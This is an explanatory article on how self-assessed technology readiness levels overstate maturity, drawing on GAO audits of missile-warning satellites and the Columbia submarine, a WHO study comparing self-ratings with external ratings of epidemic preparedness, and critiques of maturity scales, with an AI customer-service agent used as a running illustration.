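# Overstated AI capability claims: how readiness self-assessments mislead deployment decisions, and what independent evidence has done about it

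## What is a readiness level, and who assigns it?

A readiness assessment is a judgement of how close a new technology is to dependable use. Governments and companies use these assessments to decide whether to fund, buy or deploy something they have not yet seen in use for long. Often the assessment is made by the party whose technology is under review, or by someone that party directs, which makes it a self-assessment. Developers of AI agents (AI models that plan and use tools over many steps to reach a goal) make such claims about their own products. Space and defence engineers have made them for decades on a formal scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), and most of the vocabulary for discussing overstated readiness comes from their work.

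### From NASA to the Pentagon

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first readiness scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989. NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s, and *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) described each one with examples and a rough indication of the cost of reaching it.

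The scale reached the US Department of Defense largely through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) covered 23 technologies from six successful commercial firms and five weapon programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it was at when it entered product development. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch met, or were on course to meet, their cost, schedule and performance targets. Weapon programmes that accepted key technologies at level 5 or below had significant cost growth and delays. The Army's "brilliant" anti-armour submunition, a self-guiding anti-tank weapon, started with key technologies at levels 2 and 3; its cost grew by 88 percent and its schedule slipped by 62 percent.

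That evidence is only suggestive, because GAO picked the firms for their success and the managers gave their ratings in retrospect, some when they already knew about the overruns. The study that did most to spread the scale through the Pentagon therefore relied on self-assessments. The department still endorsed TRLs in 2001, and they remain in use. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists technology readiness as the first of five "readiness areas" that decide whether an invention reaches soldiers.

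### The nine levels

Each level pairs a demonstration with a place. In plain words, and following the hardware definitions in the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), the scale runs like this:

| Level | What someone has shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported a basic principle | Published research |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a practical use, still speculative | On paper |
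| 3 | Experiments bear out the key predictions about separate parts | Laboratory |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a rough assembly | Laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful assembly works alongside realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system works | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Expected conditions of use |
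| 9 | The finished system has done its job | Real missions |

A "relevant environment" is a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressful features of real use. An "operational environment" is roughly the setting of real use, such as an actual aircraft carrying the component in flight at a test range. The Department of Defense adds that one or a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough, because the evidence has to support the whole range of intended uses.

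So a rating earned in one setting may not apply in another. The same guidebook gives the example of a helmet-mounted display that reached level 6 through trials with vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots. For level 7, the Army would have to test it with infantry soldiers, who carry their computers on foot through bad weather and combat. Mankins gives a more demanding example, a spacecraft radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Weightlessness and vacuum determine whether it works at all, so even level 6 requires a flight into space.

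Ratings also go out of date. NASA explains that a proposed major improvement to a level 9 fuel cell starts at level 1, while the old design stays at 9. Experts GAO consulted said a rating remains valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. By that standard, an AI agent needs a new assessment when its developer replaces the underlying model.

The definitions for software are similar, but the evidence differs. Level 6 requires performance on full-scale, realistic problems, and level 7 requires acceptable performance under real loads, with real users, security threats and network delays.

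### How an assessment runs

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), written with help from more than 180 experts, divides an assessment into five steps: plan, identify, assess, report, and use. The Department of Defense adopted the same five steps in 2023.

The programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, writes the plan, which sets out the definitions, the kinds of evidence that will count and how dissent will be handled. The manager also drafts the list of critical technology elements, which are components that the system's success depends on and that are either new or used in a new way. The usual method is to go through the work breakdown structure, a tree of all the system's parts and tasks, and ask two sets of questions about each branch. The technical questions ask whether anyone has modified the technology or whether it will run in a different environment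 from before. The programme questions ask whether gaps in understanding it could affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology becomes a candidate for the list if at least one answer in each set is yes.

A team of outside experts then confirms or amends the list and records why it left any components off. Omissions matter because components left off the list are never rated. GAO warns that officials tend to overlook technologies they know well from earlier systems, even when the new system uses them differently.

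The manager then gives the team test reports, schematics and analyses, and the team interviews the people who ran the tests to check that the test article and environment were acceptable. The team then assigns a level to each element. It can also ask for more information or, in unusual cases, conclude that the tests were too weak to support any rating. If a large programme groups its elements, each group takes the level of its lowest-rated element, so a group with nine components at level 8 and one at level 4 is rated level 4.

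In GAO's version the team leader drafts the report. The manager may attach a written dissent, with evidence, but corrections to the text need the team's agreement. The report then goes to whoever decides on the money. Under the statute that the 2023 guidebook cites, a major weapon programme could not enter engineering and manufacturing development until a senior official certified that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, or else signed a waiver. GAO recommends level 7 at that point, with exceptions for things like spacecraft. (Congress has since reorganised the process: Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a law firm's summary, describes a shift to a portfolio-based model, so the milestone rules may not survive in that form.)

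The same GAO guide describes a Navy case in which both contractors and an independent team assessed readiness. In October 2018 the Navy awarded two contracts for prototypes of a radar-jamming pod. Each contractor had to demonstrate its technology in a relevant test environment, and each rated its own work. In July 2019 an independent Navy team reviewed those self-assessments and conducted its own assessment. Both the contractors and the team found that the technology was available, and the Navy chose a faster acquisition route partly on that basis.

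### What independence means here

GAO recommends frequent internal self-assessments, which it calls "knowledge-building", so that engineers know where they stand. Project staff can carry them out if necessary. When someone is about to commit large sums, GAO wants the assessment to involve three to five experts from outside the programme. They can be retirees, colleagues from elsewhere in the agency, or people from other laboratories, federally funded research centres or universities. GAO asks for their biographies and signed statements of independence. Programme staff may observe. If an agency cannot find enough outsiders, GAO suggests a separate review board to examine the team's approach and findings and to handle disagreements.

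A useful test of independence is whether the rated party can direct the assessors or punish them for an unwelcome result. This arrangement is awkward by that test, because in practice the programme manager usually recruits the assessors, briefs them and supplies their documents. The division of labour has also changed, so "independently assessed" can describe any of three versions. Under the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), an independent review team conducted the assessment. Under the department's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* (2011), the programme manager conducted it with help from independent experts. Under the 2023 guidebook, the manager appoints the experts, in consultation with the department's research office and with superiors' approval. The experts assign the levels, and the manager prepares the report of their findings.

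### Maturity models

The TRL scale is a maturity model, meaning a scale that places an organisation, process or product on ordered levels, each with stated requirements. The best-known example in software is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University for the Department of Defense. It rates how an organisation works. At level 1, projects depend on improvisation; at level 3, standard processes apply across the organisation; and at level 5, the organisation uses measurements to keep improving those processes. A firm at CMMI level 5 may well be selling a product at TRL 4, because a TRL rates what a technology has been shown to do rather than how its developer works.

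New readiness scales keep appearing to cover what older ones leave out. In August 2025, the Department of Defense adopted a scale for "human readiness" because it had no measure of whether people could use a technology safely and effectively (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Claims about AI agents tend to treat three properties as one, though each needs separate evidence. A customer of an online furniture shop might tell its customer-service agent that a table has arrived with a cracked leg. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and then pays a refund, sends a spare part or passes the case to staff.

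*Capability* is what the agent can do at least sometimes under stated conditions. For example, a refund is more complicated when the customer paid partly with a gift card. If the agent gets such a refund right once, it has that capability, and one genuine recording is enough to prove it.

*Reliability* is how consistently, predictably and safely the agent does the task when runs and conditions vary. Suppose it handles the same case ten times, with the complaint reworded and the order database running slowly. If it succeeds in eight runs and pays the refund twice in each of the other two, it is capable of the task but has poor reliability. How it fails matters as well as how often, because passing those two to staff would have cost much less.

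*Autonomy* is how much the agent does without human direction, correction or approval. A shop whose staff approve every refund may get excellent results from an agent with little autonomy. If the shop drops the approval step, the agent becomes more autonomous but no better at handling refunds.

The Department of Defense notes that readiness assessments may leave out reliability and system safety, so even a carefully assigned TRL does not establish that a system is reliable or safe.

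### Claim inflation

Claim inflation is the amount by which a claimed level or score exceeds what an independent check of the same thing finds:

claim inflation = claimed level − independently found level

If a contractor claims TRL 7 and outside experts find TRL 5, the inflation is two levels. If the furniture shop's supplier claims that the agent resolves 90 percent of requests without staff, and an outside tester finds 70 percent, the inflation is 20 percentage points. Inflation can also be negative, when a developer claims less than outsiders find.

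The claimed and tested figures must describe the same task, version and conditions, or the difference between them will reflect those mismatches. The tested figure also has sampling error. A result of 35 successes in 50 requests is consistent with a true rate of about 56 to 81 percent, which excludes the claimed 90 percent but leaves the size of the gap uncertain. TRLs are ranks, so the steps between them may not be equal. GAO points out that moving from level 3 to 4 may take a very different amount of effort from moving from 6 to 7, so an overstatement of two levels near the top of the scale may mean far more unfinished work than one of two levels near the bottom.

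The definition doesn't imply bad faith. The supplier might be lying, advertising 90 percent when it recorded 70 in its logs. It might be optimistic, having tested the agent on tidy requests written by its own engineers and sincerely expected real customers to behave the same way. Or the supplier and the tester might define "resolves" differently. If the supplier counts every conversation in which the customer stops replying, and the tester counts only those in which the customer got the right outcome, both can report accurately and still differ by 20 points.

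The defence world provides good evidence of both optimism and unclear definitions. GAO calls optimism "pervasive" in acquisition programmes and singles out contractors before a contract award, when a promising rating helps them win the contract. It also reports that "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" environment often mean different things to different organisations, and levels 5 to 7 depend on these terms. Deliberate falsehood is harder to document. GAO's closest evidence is anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced ratings under budget or schedule pressure, and they may have been lying or may have convinced themselves that the ratings were right.

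The causes call for different remedies. Penalties may deter lying, but they do little to correct sincere optimism, so in that case someone else needs to run the test. If people disagree about what "resolves" means, they need a written definition before testing.

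## How far do self-assessed levels differ from what auditors find?

In January 2026 GAO published *Missile Warning Satellites*, an audit of the Space Development Agency, the part of the US Space Force that is building a large constellation of satellites to detect and track missiles. Most of the audit concerns schedules, costs and requirements, but GAO also compared the agency's readiness ratings with what its contractors had demonstrated. The ratings were too high, and GAO published enough detail to trace how that happened.

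The agency plans to put at least 300 to 500 satellites into low Earth orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the agency buys them in batches called tranches and awards contracts for a new tranche every two years. Tranche 0 (28 planned satellites) was a demonstration. The agency expects real military use from Tranche 1 (165 planned satellites) and Tranche 2 (254). In each tranche, some satellites carry infrared sensors to detect missiles, and the others relay data by laser.

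This arrangement is meant to save time. The average US weapon system takes about 12 years to reach its users. To keep to a two-year cycle, the agency decided to adapt proven commercial products.

### The agency's ratings and GAO's findings

In documents from August 2024, the agency stated that its tracking satellites had demonstrated TRL 6 before Tranche 1 began and TRL 7 before Tranche 2 began. GAO found this was inaccurate. L3Harris, which has contracts in all three tranches, was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit. Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space had not demonstrated tracking satellites in low Earth orbit before the tranches began.

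In a July 2024 self-assessment, the agency put Tranche 1 at TRL 7 and Tranche 2 at TRL 8, although Tranche 2 was further behind in design and development. It also expected Tranche 1 to reach TRL 9 after one successful demonstration in orbit. GAO pointed out that such a demonstration meets TRL 7, because TRL 9 requires successful missions.

GAO did not publish its own rating of the satellites, so nobody can calculate how much the levels were overstated for a whole tranche. The TRL 7 claim is wrong, since level 7 requires a prototype in the real setting, which for a satellite is space. The TRL 6 claim is harder to judge because a technology that has not flown in orbit can still earn level 6 through a ground test in simulated space conditions. GAO wrote in its 1999 study that level 6 was the highest a space technology could reach without flying.

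The flight software is better evidence. One Tranche 1 contractor rated its flight software at TRL 4 when the programme started. GAO rates a group of technologies at the level of its least mature element, so this contractor's satellite was at TRL 4 at best, and the agency's claim of TRL 6 was at least two levels too high. The contractor planned to bring the software to TRL 6 by its critical design review, when a design should be stable enough to build. It missed that target and had to do unplanned work to catch up.

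In this instance the contractor's own rating was frank. The low number existed, and the agency still reported a high one.

### How the ratings came to be too high

The 2026 audit and GAO's earlier audit of the same agency, *Laser Communications* (2025), suggest a four-step sequence of errors, though GAO doesn't set out that sequence itself.

The agency's first mistake was to rely on evidence from a different use. It called technologies mature because many proven commercial products were on the market, but contractors had to modify those products to track missiles from low orbit. The "bus", the body of the spacecraft that supplies power, propulsion and pointing, needed significant unplanned development. A commercial bus that has flown for years may deserve TRL 9 for its old job but still not point accurately enough for laser links, which are more demanding than some other payloads. Similarly,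 the company building the ground system planned to reuse a large amount of existing code, but the code was outdated and violated the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules. The company's estimate for that work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. The furniture shop from the previous section would make the same mistake if it took an agent's good record with airline bookings as proof that the agent can handle broken tables.

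In its submission to the Defense Department, the agency also rated the whole tracking satellite as a single critical technology element. Such a satellite contains an infrared payload, laser terminals, flight software and other technologies, all at different stages. Readers of the submission could not tell from the single rating that one contractor's software had started at TRL 4. The rating also left out much of the work of integrating these parts, and the department's own guidebook identifies neglected integration as a significant cause of system failure.

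The agency told GAO that it relied on contractors' informal assessments, and GAO concluded that the agency had not reviewed the critical technologies well enough to know whether those assessments were accurate. The agency buys its satellites through a fast-track route that Congress has exempted from much of the usual acquisition process, but the department's guidebook still advises a shortened assessment when a prototype contains new technology that nobody has assessed. Contractors had a commercial reason to look ready early. One told GAO that it would not have bid again if it had lost the Tranche 2 competition, because it would have fallen too far behind. GAO presents no evidence that any company inflated a rating for that reason, but the agency's limited review would probably have missed it.

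Finally, the agency lowered the goal of the test. It had planned for Tranche 0 to demonstrate a "mesh network", in which satellites pass data to one another by laser and reroute it when a link fails. GAO identified eight laser capabilities that such a network needs. By December 2024, one of the four contractors had demonstrated three, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. In its reply to the 2025 audit, the Defense Department described the goal of Tranche 0 as showing that a mesh network was *feasible*, and maintained that the agency had met its minimum goal. GAO answered that the agency had lowered that minimum.

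The agency also scaled back its missile-tracking test. It had planned a final event in which satellites would detect advanced threats, such as hypersonic weapons, without prompting and send the tracks through the network to the ground. It replaced this with a series of smaller demonstrations, in which an operator commanded the satellite to start recording, the satellite recorded for ten minutes, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. The agency did track a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight, but this is still some way from the constant watch and near-real-time warning that the system has to provide.

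A related experiment, which the agency ran with two military research organisations, had a similar result. Two satellites made a laser link at 113 kilometres, but propulsion trouble kept them from trying the planned 2,400. Officials said the experiment had met all its planned objectives and missed only some "stretch goals". The agency's contracts require links of up to 6,500 kilometres.

The agency lowered its goals for the Tranche 0 demonstration but kept its plans for the later tranches, which the demonstration should have supported. It awarded the initial contracts for Tranches 1 and 2, worth about $9.5 billion, before any Tranche 0 contractor had demonstrated the required laser capabilities in space. Tranche 1 needs about ten times as many laser terminals as Tranche 0, spread across ten orbital planes instead of three. Lowering a goal can be sensible, because engineers learn during a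 demonstration what they can achieve. The agency also says that frequent new tranches, on a fixed two-year schedule, let it respond to changing threats, add new technology and attract companies that don't usually work for the military.

### Extra work, late launches and the department's response

GAO found that the overestimates led to unplanned work, which lengthened schedules that were already late. The first Tranche 1 relay satellites launched in September 2025, a year after the original date. The Space Development Agency attributes that delay to its supply chain, and it awarded two contractors $40 million in incentive fees to help meet the revised date.

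The tracking satellites slipped further, and here too the contractors recorded the delay before the agency reported it. In June 2024 both contractors' schedules showed they would miss their launch dates of April and June 2025. A month later the agency told GAO that launches would begin in April 2025 as planned. It then moved the date to the autumn of 2025, and by the time of the audit it expected the first launch in May 2026.

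Raytheon won a contract for seven additional tracking satellites in February 2023, but it asked to terminate the contract before the end of the year and dropped out of production. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated the system's complexity, including what a satellite must do by itself when it loses its connection to the ground. They did not think they could finish the extra software on schedule.

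These effects don't measure the harm from overstated readiness alone, because GAO doesn't separate delay caused by immature technology from delay caused by late parts, unclear requirements and hurried negotiations. Some of the delay would have occurred even with accurate ratings, but accurate ratings would have given the agency a chance to plan for the work.

The Defense Department agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations, including the one on readiness, and partly agreed with the sixth, on cost data. On readiness, GAO wants the agency to carry out and document a tailored assessment of the new critical technologies in each tranche, starting with Tranche 3. GAO sent the department a draft in July 2025. In December, a month before the department formally replied, the agency reported awarding about $3.5 billion in Tranche 3 contracts for 72 tracking satellites. GAO lists all six recommendations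 as open, so it has not yet confirmed that the agency has carried out any of them.

### Leaving technologies off the list

An incomplete list of critical technologies can also make a programme look readier than it is. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017) describes a case in one of the most expensive US weapon programmes, the Navy's $128 billion plan to develop and buy 12 nuclear-armed submarines. The first had to begin patrols in fiscal year 2031, as older boats retired.

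In its 2015 readiness assessment of the submarine, the Navy named two critical technologies. One was a system in the stern, whose details are secret. It was at TRL 4 when the programme formally began in January 2017 and needed a waiver from the usual requirement of TRL 6. The other was equipment for removing carbon dioxide from the air on board. GAO applied its own criteria to the submarine's main technologies and found four more critical ones.

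| Technology | Why the Navy left it off | Why GAO would include it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric-drive power system | New and important, but not a "technology development effort" | Unlike earlier US electric drives, and without a full-scale test |
| Nuclear reactor | A separate office, Naval Reactors, manages it | A new design that must last longer than any before it |
| Propulsor (which drives the boat) and the stern around it | Used in a new way, but not in an unproven environment | New designs, with the final version still to choose |
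| Missile compartment | The assessment team did not evaluate it | Not new, but any delay would hold up the hull |

Most of the disagreement is over the phrase "technology development effort", which the Navy never defined. Under the Navy's criteria, a new, unproven and essential technology counted as critical only if it was also such an effort. The assessment team accepted that the electric drive met the other conditions but excluded it for failing this one.

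The omissions mattered because the Defense Department used the assessment to certify to Congress that the submarine's technologies had reached TRL 6. When GAO wrote its report, the Navy did not have to update Congress on the four omitted technologies until after it had asked for another $8.7 billion to build the first submarine.

As with the satellites, Navy engineers knew more about the risks than the official assessment included. Other Navy documents listed three of the four as "key technical efforts" and included plans for managing them.

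The department rejected GAO's view, saying the Navy had met every legal requirement and had followed a 2011 instruction to assess technology maturity "as opposed to engineering and integration risk". It argued that GAO's criteria would make nearly every system on a submarine a critical technology. It added that demonstrating TRL 7 so early was unrealistic, because some systems are hard to test in real conditions before the submarine exists. GAO accepted that not every test would take place at sea, but it wanted a prototype close to the final design, which the Navy could test on land. On the 2011 instruction, GAO replied that neither the department nor the Navy had defined "engineering and integration risk", so nobody could tell how the Navy had separated it from technology maturity.

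Of the four technologies, GAO's case is weakest for the missile compartment, which GAO itself judged was not new but included because of the effects a delay would have. The comparison may also be unfair, because GAO measured the Navy's 2015 work against a guide that GAO published in 2016, although it argued that the department's own 2011 definition was already broader than the Navy's.

The propulsor is the strongest example. In its reply, the department rated it at TRL 9 because the Navy's Virginia-class submarines already use the technology. But the Columbia class needed a propulsor with a different size, weight and speed of rotation, and the Navy had not finished designing it. GAO wrote that the propulsor would reach TRL 6 or 7 once a production-like prototype had been tested, and no such test had taken place. This implies that the propulsor was below TRL 6, at least four levels lower than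 the department's rating.

In December 2017, while GAO was finishing its report, a new law required the Navy to report to Congress on the submarine's technologies. GAO had been about to suggest the same thing, so it dropped the suggestion.

### Low readiness and cost growth

GAO could only forecast what the submarine's immature technologies would cost. Its 1999 study is still useful because it includes four products for which GAO could compare the technologies' readiness at launch with what happened afterwards.

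| Product | TRL of the technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

Four products is a very small sample, GAO chose successful firms, and a car is easier to develop than an attack helicopter. GAO warned that the Comanche's problems came from changes to its scope, funding and pace as well as from immature technology.

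A comparison within the Comanche programme avoids some of these problems, because its technologies shared a customer and budget troubles. The engine and rotor entered the programme at TRL 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The integrated electronics and the infrared night-vision system entered at TRL 3. About ten years later neither had got past TRL 5, and both had added to the helicopter's cost and delay. The submunition's acoustic sensor, which was supposed to find tanks by their sound, was a similar weak point. It was at TRL 2 when that programme started, and the Army did not build a prototype for more than six years.

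The study links cost growth to low readiness, which is different from overstated readiness. A manager who knows that a technology is at TRL 3 can wait for it, ask for less or set aside money and time. Hughes delayed its satellite while the solar cells matured, which took more than ten years. GAO found that risk assessments in the troubled military programmes often failed to identify high risks. An overstated TRL does similar harm, because the manager learns of the problem only after those choices have become more expensive. Industry experts estimated that solving a technology problem before product development starts costs about a tenth as much as solving it afterwards.

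### A measured average from epidemic preparedness

Public health, unlike defence, has a large set of self-ratings alongside outside ratings of the same things. The International Health Regulations require states to report regularly to the World Health Organization (WHO) on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. States do this through an annual self-assessment, the SPAR. A state can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which outside experts work with national ones and score many of the same capacities. WHO introduced the JEE in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and a review committee's advice to stop relying on self-assessment alone.

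*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared states' self-assessments with evaluators' assessments in 108 cases, from 93 states, where both were completed in the same year between 2016 and 2023. WHO experts matched the items that measured the same capacity, such as laboratory testing or disease surveillance, which produced 1,445 pairs of scores. Both tools now use levels from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied each level by 20 to get a score out of 100. If a state rates its laboratories at level 4 and the evaluators rate them at level 3, the gap is 20 points.

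Self-ratings averaged 13.2 points higher than the external ratings (95 percent confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level. They were higher on 25 of the 29 matched items, and the average gap exceeded 20 points for early-warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control. The gap was about 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries and 17 in lower-middle-income countries, so wealth alone does not explain it.

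The researchers think outside teams tend to demand evidence that a capacity works to a global standard, while national officials may be satisfied that it exists. A health ministry with a written plan for tracing infections could therefore score well in its own assessment and poorly in an outside one.

The gap was largest for states in the middle of the scale, with average scores between 40 and 80, or roughly levels 3 and 4. This is partly because scores near the ends of the scale have less room to differ. On a five-level scale, two scores that average 90 can only be 80 and 100, whereas two that average 60 can be as far apart as 20 and 100. Bishowkarma and colleagues also suspect the wording of the middle levels, which relies on qualitative terms that leave more room for interpretation.

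The gap narrowed over time. It averaged 20 points in the assessments of 2016 and 2017, 8 points from 2018 to 2020, and 6 points from July 2022 to the end of 2023. It widened slightly in between, but only three states completed a JEE during that part of the pandemic. The researchers attribute much of the narrowing to revisions of the two tools. The latest editions use an incremental scoring scheme and have 28 matching items, up from 11 at the start. They also separate topics that earlier editions combined, such as general infection control and infections caught in hospital.

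If that explanation is right, unclear definitions caused a good part of the early disagreement, because the SPAR remained a self-assessment throughout. Some of the original 20 points may be a product of the conversion, though, because the questionnaire that states first filled in did not use the five levels. The groups of states also differed from period to period, which makes the periods harder to compare. In the latest period the researchers found no significant difference on 25 of the 28 items, but with only 22 evaluations they could easily have missed a moderate gap. The average difference was still above zero, and in Europe agreement got worse.

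The external score isn't necessarily correct either. There is no gold standard for preparedness, and a JEE result depends on who is on the team. Earlier studies found no clear association between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 13.2 points therefore measure how much higher states scored themselves than their evaluators did, and the states may sometimes have been right. All the researchers work for WHO, which designed both tools and has an interest in their agreement.

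### How common is overstatement?

The audits show that overstated readiness occurs in large programmes with experienced staff, and they show some of the ways it comes about, but they can't establish how often it happens. GAO did not choose either programme at random. Congressional committees requested both reviews, and they tend to ask about programmes that are costly, urgent or already in difficulty. Accurate ratings rarely make news, and auditors have little to report when a contractor understates its readiness. Self-assessments can hold up under review, as they did for the Navy's radar-jamming pod, where an independent team agreed with the contractors.

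An audit finding also depends on the auditor's standard. GAO generally wants TRL 7 where the Defense Department accepts TRL 6, and it defines critical technologies more broadly than the Navy did. Counting every GAO criticism as an inflated self-assessment would mix overstated claims with disputes about what the standard should be.

The epidemic-preparedness comparison comes closer to giving a rate, but its states selected themselves, since the JEE is voluntary and needs funding and political support. Just over half of the 108 evaluations took place in Africa, and only two in the Americas. States that expect outside experts in the same year may rate themselves more carefully, in which case the true average gap would be larger. They may equally have the least developed capacities and the most room for disagreement. Governments reporting to WHO also have different motives from a company trying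 to win a contract, so two-thirds of a level is a poor guess at the gap for contractors or AI developers. A better estimate would need outsiders to re-rate a random sample of claims without knowing the original scores, which neither GAO nor Bishowkarma and colleagues set out to do.

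## What goes wrong with maturity scales even when they are filled in honestly?

Honest ratings would have spared the programmes in those audits some trouble, but even an honest TRL reduces a lot of testing to one digit, and readers often take that digit to mean more than it does. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed 19 engineers and managers at seven organisations that use the scale, including NASA, BP and Google, and sorted their complaints into 15 problems, few of which involve dishonesty.

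### Levels have an order but no fixed spacing

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) form an ordinal scale, as Bakke and Haskins (2018) point out. Unlike the metres engineers usually work with, the steps between levels are not necessarily equal, so averages of TRLs are unreliable.

Suppose the furniture shop is comparing two agents, each with one part that finds orders and one that pays refunds. Agent A's parts are at levels 9 and 3, which average 6. Agent B's are at 5 and 6, which average 5.5, so A looks readier. The shop then replaces each level with the months of work it usually takes to get there, using invented figures: 2 for level 3, 14 for level 5, 20 for level 6 and 24 for level 9. A now averages 13 and B averages 17, so B looks readier. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. The shop also can't tell from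 either average that A's refund part is still a laboratory experiment.

The "system readiness level" involves the same mistake in a more elaborate form. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez proposed it because a TRL rates one technology and most products combine many. It uses each technology's TRL and a second nine-level rating for each connection between technologies. A formula rescales both ratings so that the top level equals 1, multiplies them and averages the results.

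Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, a conference talk, showed where this leads. One of his examples has three technologies, at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The connection between the first and second is at level 1, the lowest. The connection between the second and third is at level 7, and the first and third are not connected. The third technology then scores:

(7/9 × 6/9 + 1 × 6/9) ÷ 2 = 0.59

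The second term is the technology's own TRL, and the formula divides by two because it counts the technology itself and its one neighbour. If engineers now add a perfect connection to the first technology, the third scores:

(9/9 × 9/9 + 7/9 × 6/9 + 1 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.73

The component's own TRL is worth only 6/9, or 0.67. Nobody has tested the component any further, but it now scores higher than that because a neighbouring component is mature. The score for the whole system rises from 0.52 to 0.58, and readers can't tell from either figure that one of the connections is still at level 1.

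Kujawski prefers to report the two minimums (here 6 for the technologies and 1 for the connections) or to count the parts at each level. He is not neutral, and his slides call the index "attractively deceitful". They also reprint an email in which Sauser replies that there are counterarguments and that the index has been working well for customers. That is weak support, because customers can be happy with a number that misleads them. Systems engineers at John Deere, a maker of farm machinery, tried the index on one of their projects and dropped it. One of them told Olechowski and colleagues, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

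Rating a whole system at the level of its least mature part, as GAO does for groups of technologies, avoids arithmetic on the levels. It reliably flags a problem but doesn't show how large the problem is, so it can cause needless alarm. A BP manager described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, with new valves that nobody had tested under the sea. Because the valves were at technology readiness level (TRL) 3, the whole device was downgraded to TRL 3. "Management gets a minor stroke," the manager said, although some time in a pressure chamber would have brought the valves up to TRL 5 with little effort.

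### A level doesn't forecast the work that remains

Those valves and the Comanche helicopter's night-vision system from the previous section both started at TRL 3. The valves needed a quick test to reach level 5, while the night-vision system had still not got past level 5 after about ten years. A TRL records which tests a technology has passed, so someone who knows only the level can't tell these two cases apart.

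In *Part 2* of a series on the scale, Klessova and Engell set out to predict the effort a project still needs, using a refined definition of the levels drawn from 38 development processes. Their definition allows projects to take different routes up the scale. Some teams integrate new components early and others late, and the amount of testing at each stage varies, so two projects at the same level may have very different work left to do. At the time of the 2015 interviews, NASA had no standard way to estimate the remaining effort.

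A level also holds only for the setting in which the technology was demonstrated. Under NASA's handbook, a component keeps TRL 9 only if an identical unit has worked in an identical configuration and environment. If the configuration changes, the component drops to TRL 5. By this rule, the furniture shop's agent would lose its rating when the shop connected it to a new order database. In practice, people find the rule hard to accept. A NASA interviewee told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether one new part should lower the rating of an entire proven vehicle.

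### Good parts can fail together

The shop's order database might store prices in cents while its refund tool reads them as whole euros. Each part would pass its own tests, but together they would refund a €40 lamp as €4,000.

TRLs cover integration from level 6 upwards, where the definition requires a prototype of the system or a major part of it, but many assessors rate components one at a time. An oil and gas consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that assessments typically ignore the interfaces, and that it is "not unusual" for two pieces of equipment to mismatch or to need several attempts before they work together. Giving the whole product a single level can hide an immature component, as it did with the tracking satellites' flight software.

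People who use TRLs consider integration their worst problem. In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016), 113 people picked the most and least critical problems in each of 15 sets of five. When integration was in the set, they chose it as the most critical 42 percent of the time and as the least critical 5 percent of the time. Immature interfaces, changed environments and the lack of an overall measure came next. The researchers recruited mainly through a society of systems engineers, whose job is to make parts work together, so people in other professions might have ranked the problems differently.

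Subjectivity ranked only ninth in the survey, and respondents were divided on it. They chose it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times.

### Honest raters disagree

The interviews suggest that people can use a maturity scale honestly and still disagree about a technology's level. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, everyone reads the definition before a review, but one reviewer may take "demonstration" to mean a physical test while another, also in good faith, accepts a simulation. Divisions of Alstom, which builds power systems, use at least three versions of the scale. A John Deere manager said that whoever favours a technology "inevitably" rates it higher than everyone else does, which can happen without anyone lying.

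These anecdotes from interviews show that raters disagree, but not by how much, because Olechowski and colleagues did not test how often several people rating the same technology agreed.

### The case for a rough common language

Engineers know most of these objections and use the scale anyway. When a research group hands a sensor to a product team, both need a short way to describe what the group has shown. "Level 5" does that tolerably well and prompts useful questions about what the group tested and where. GAO defends TRLs as a common language of this kind but agrees with the critics on several points. According to its guide, an assessment is more than a single number, and it does not assign a level of risk or measure whether a programme can meet its cost and schedule.

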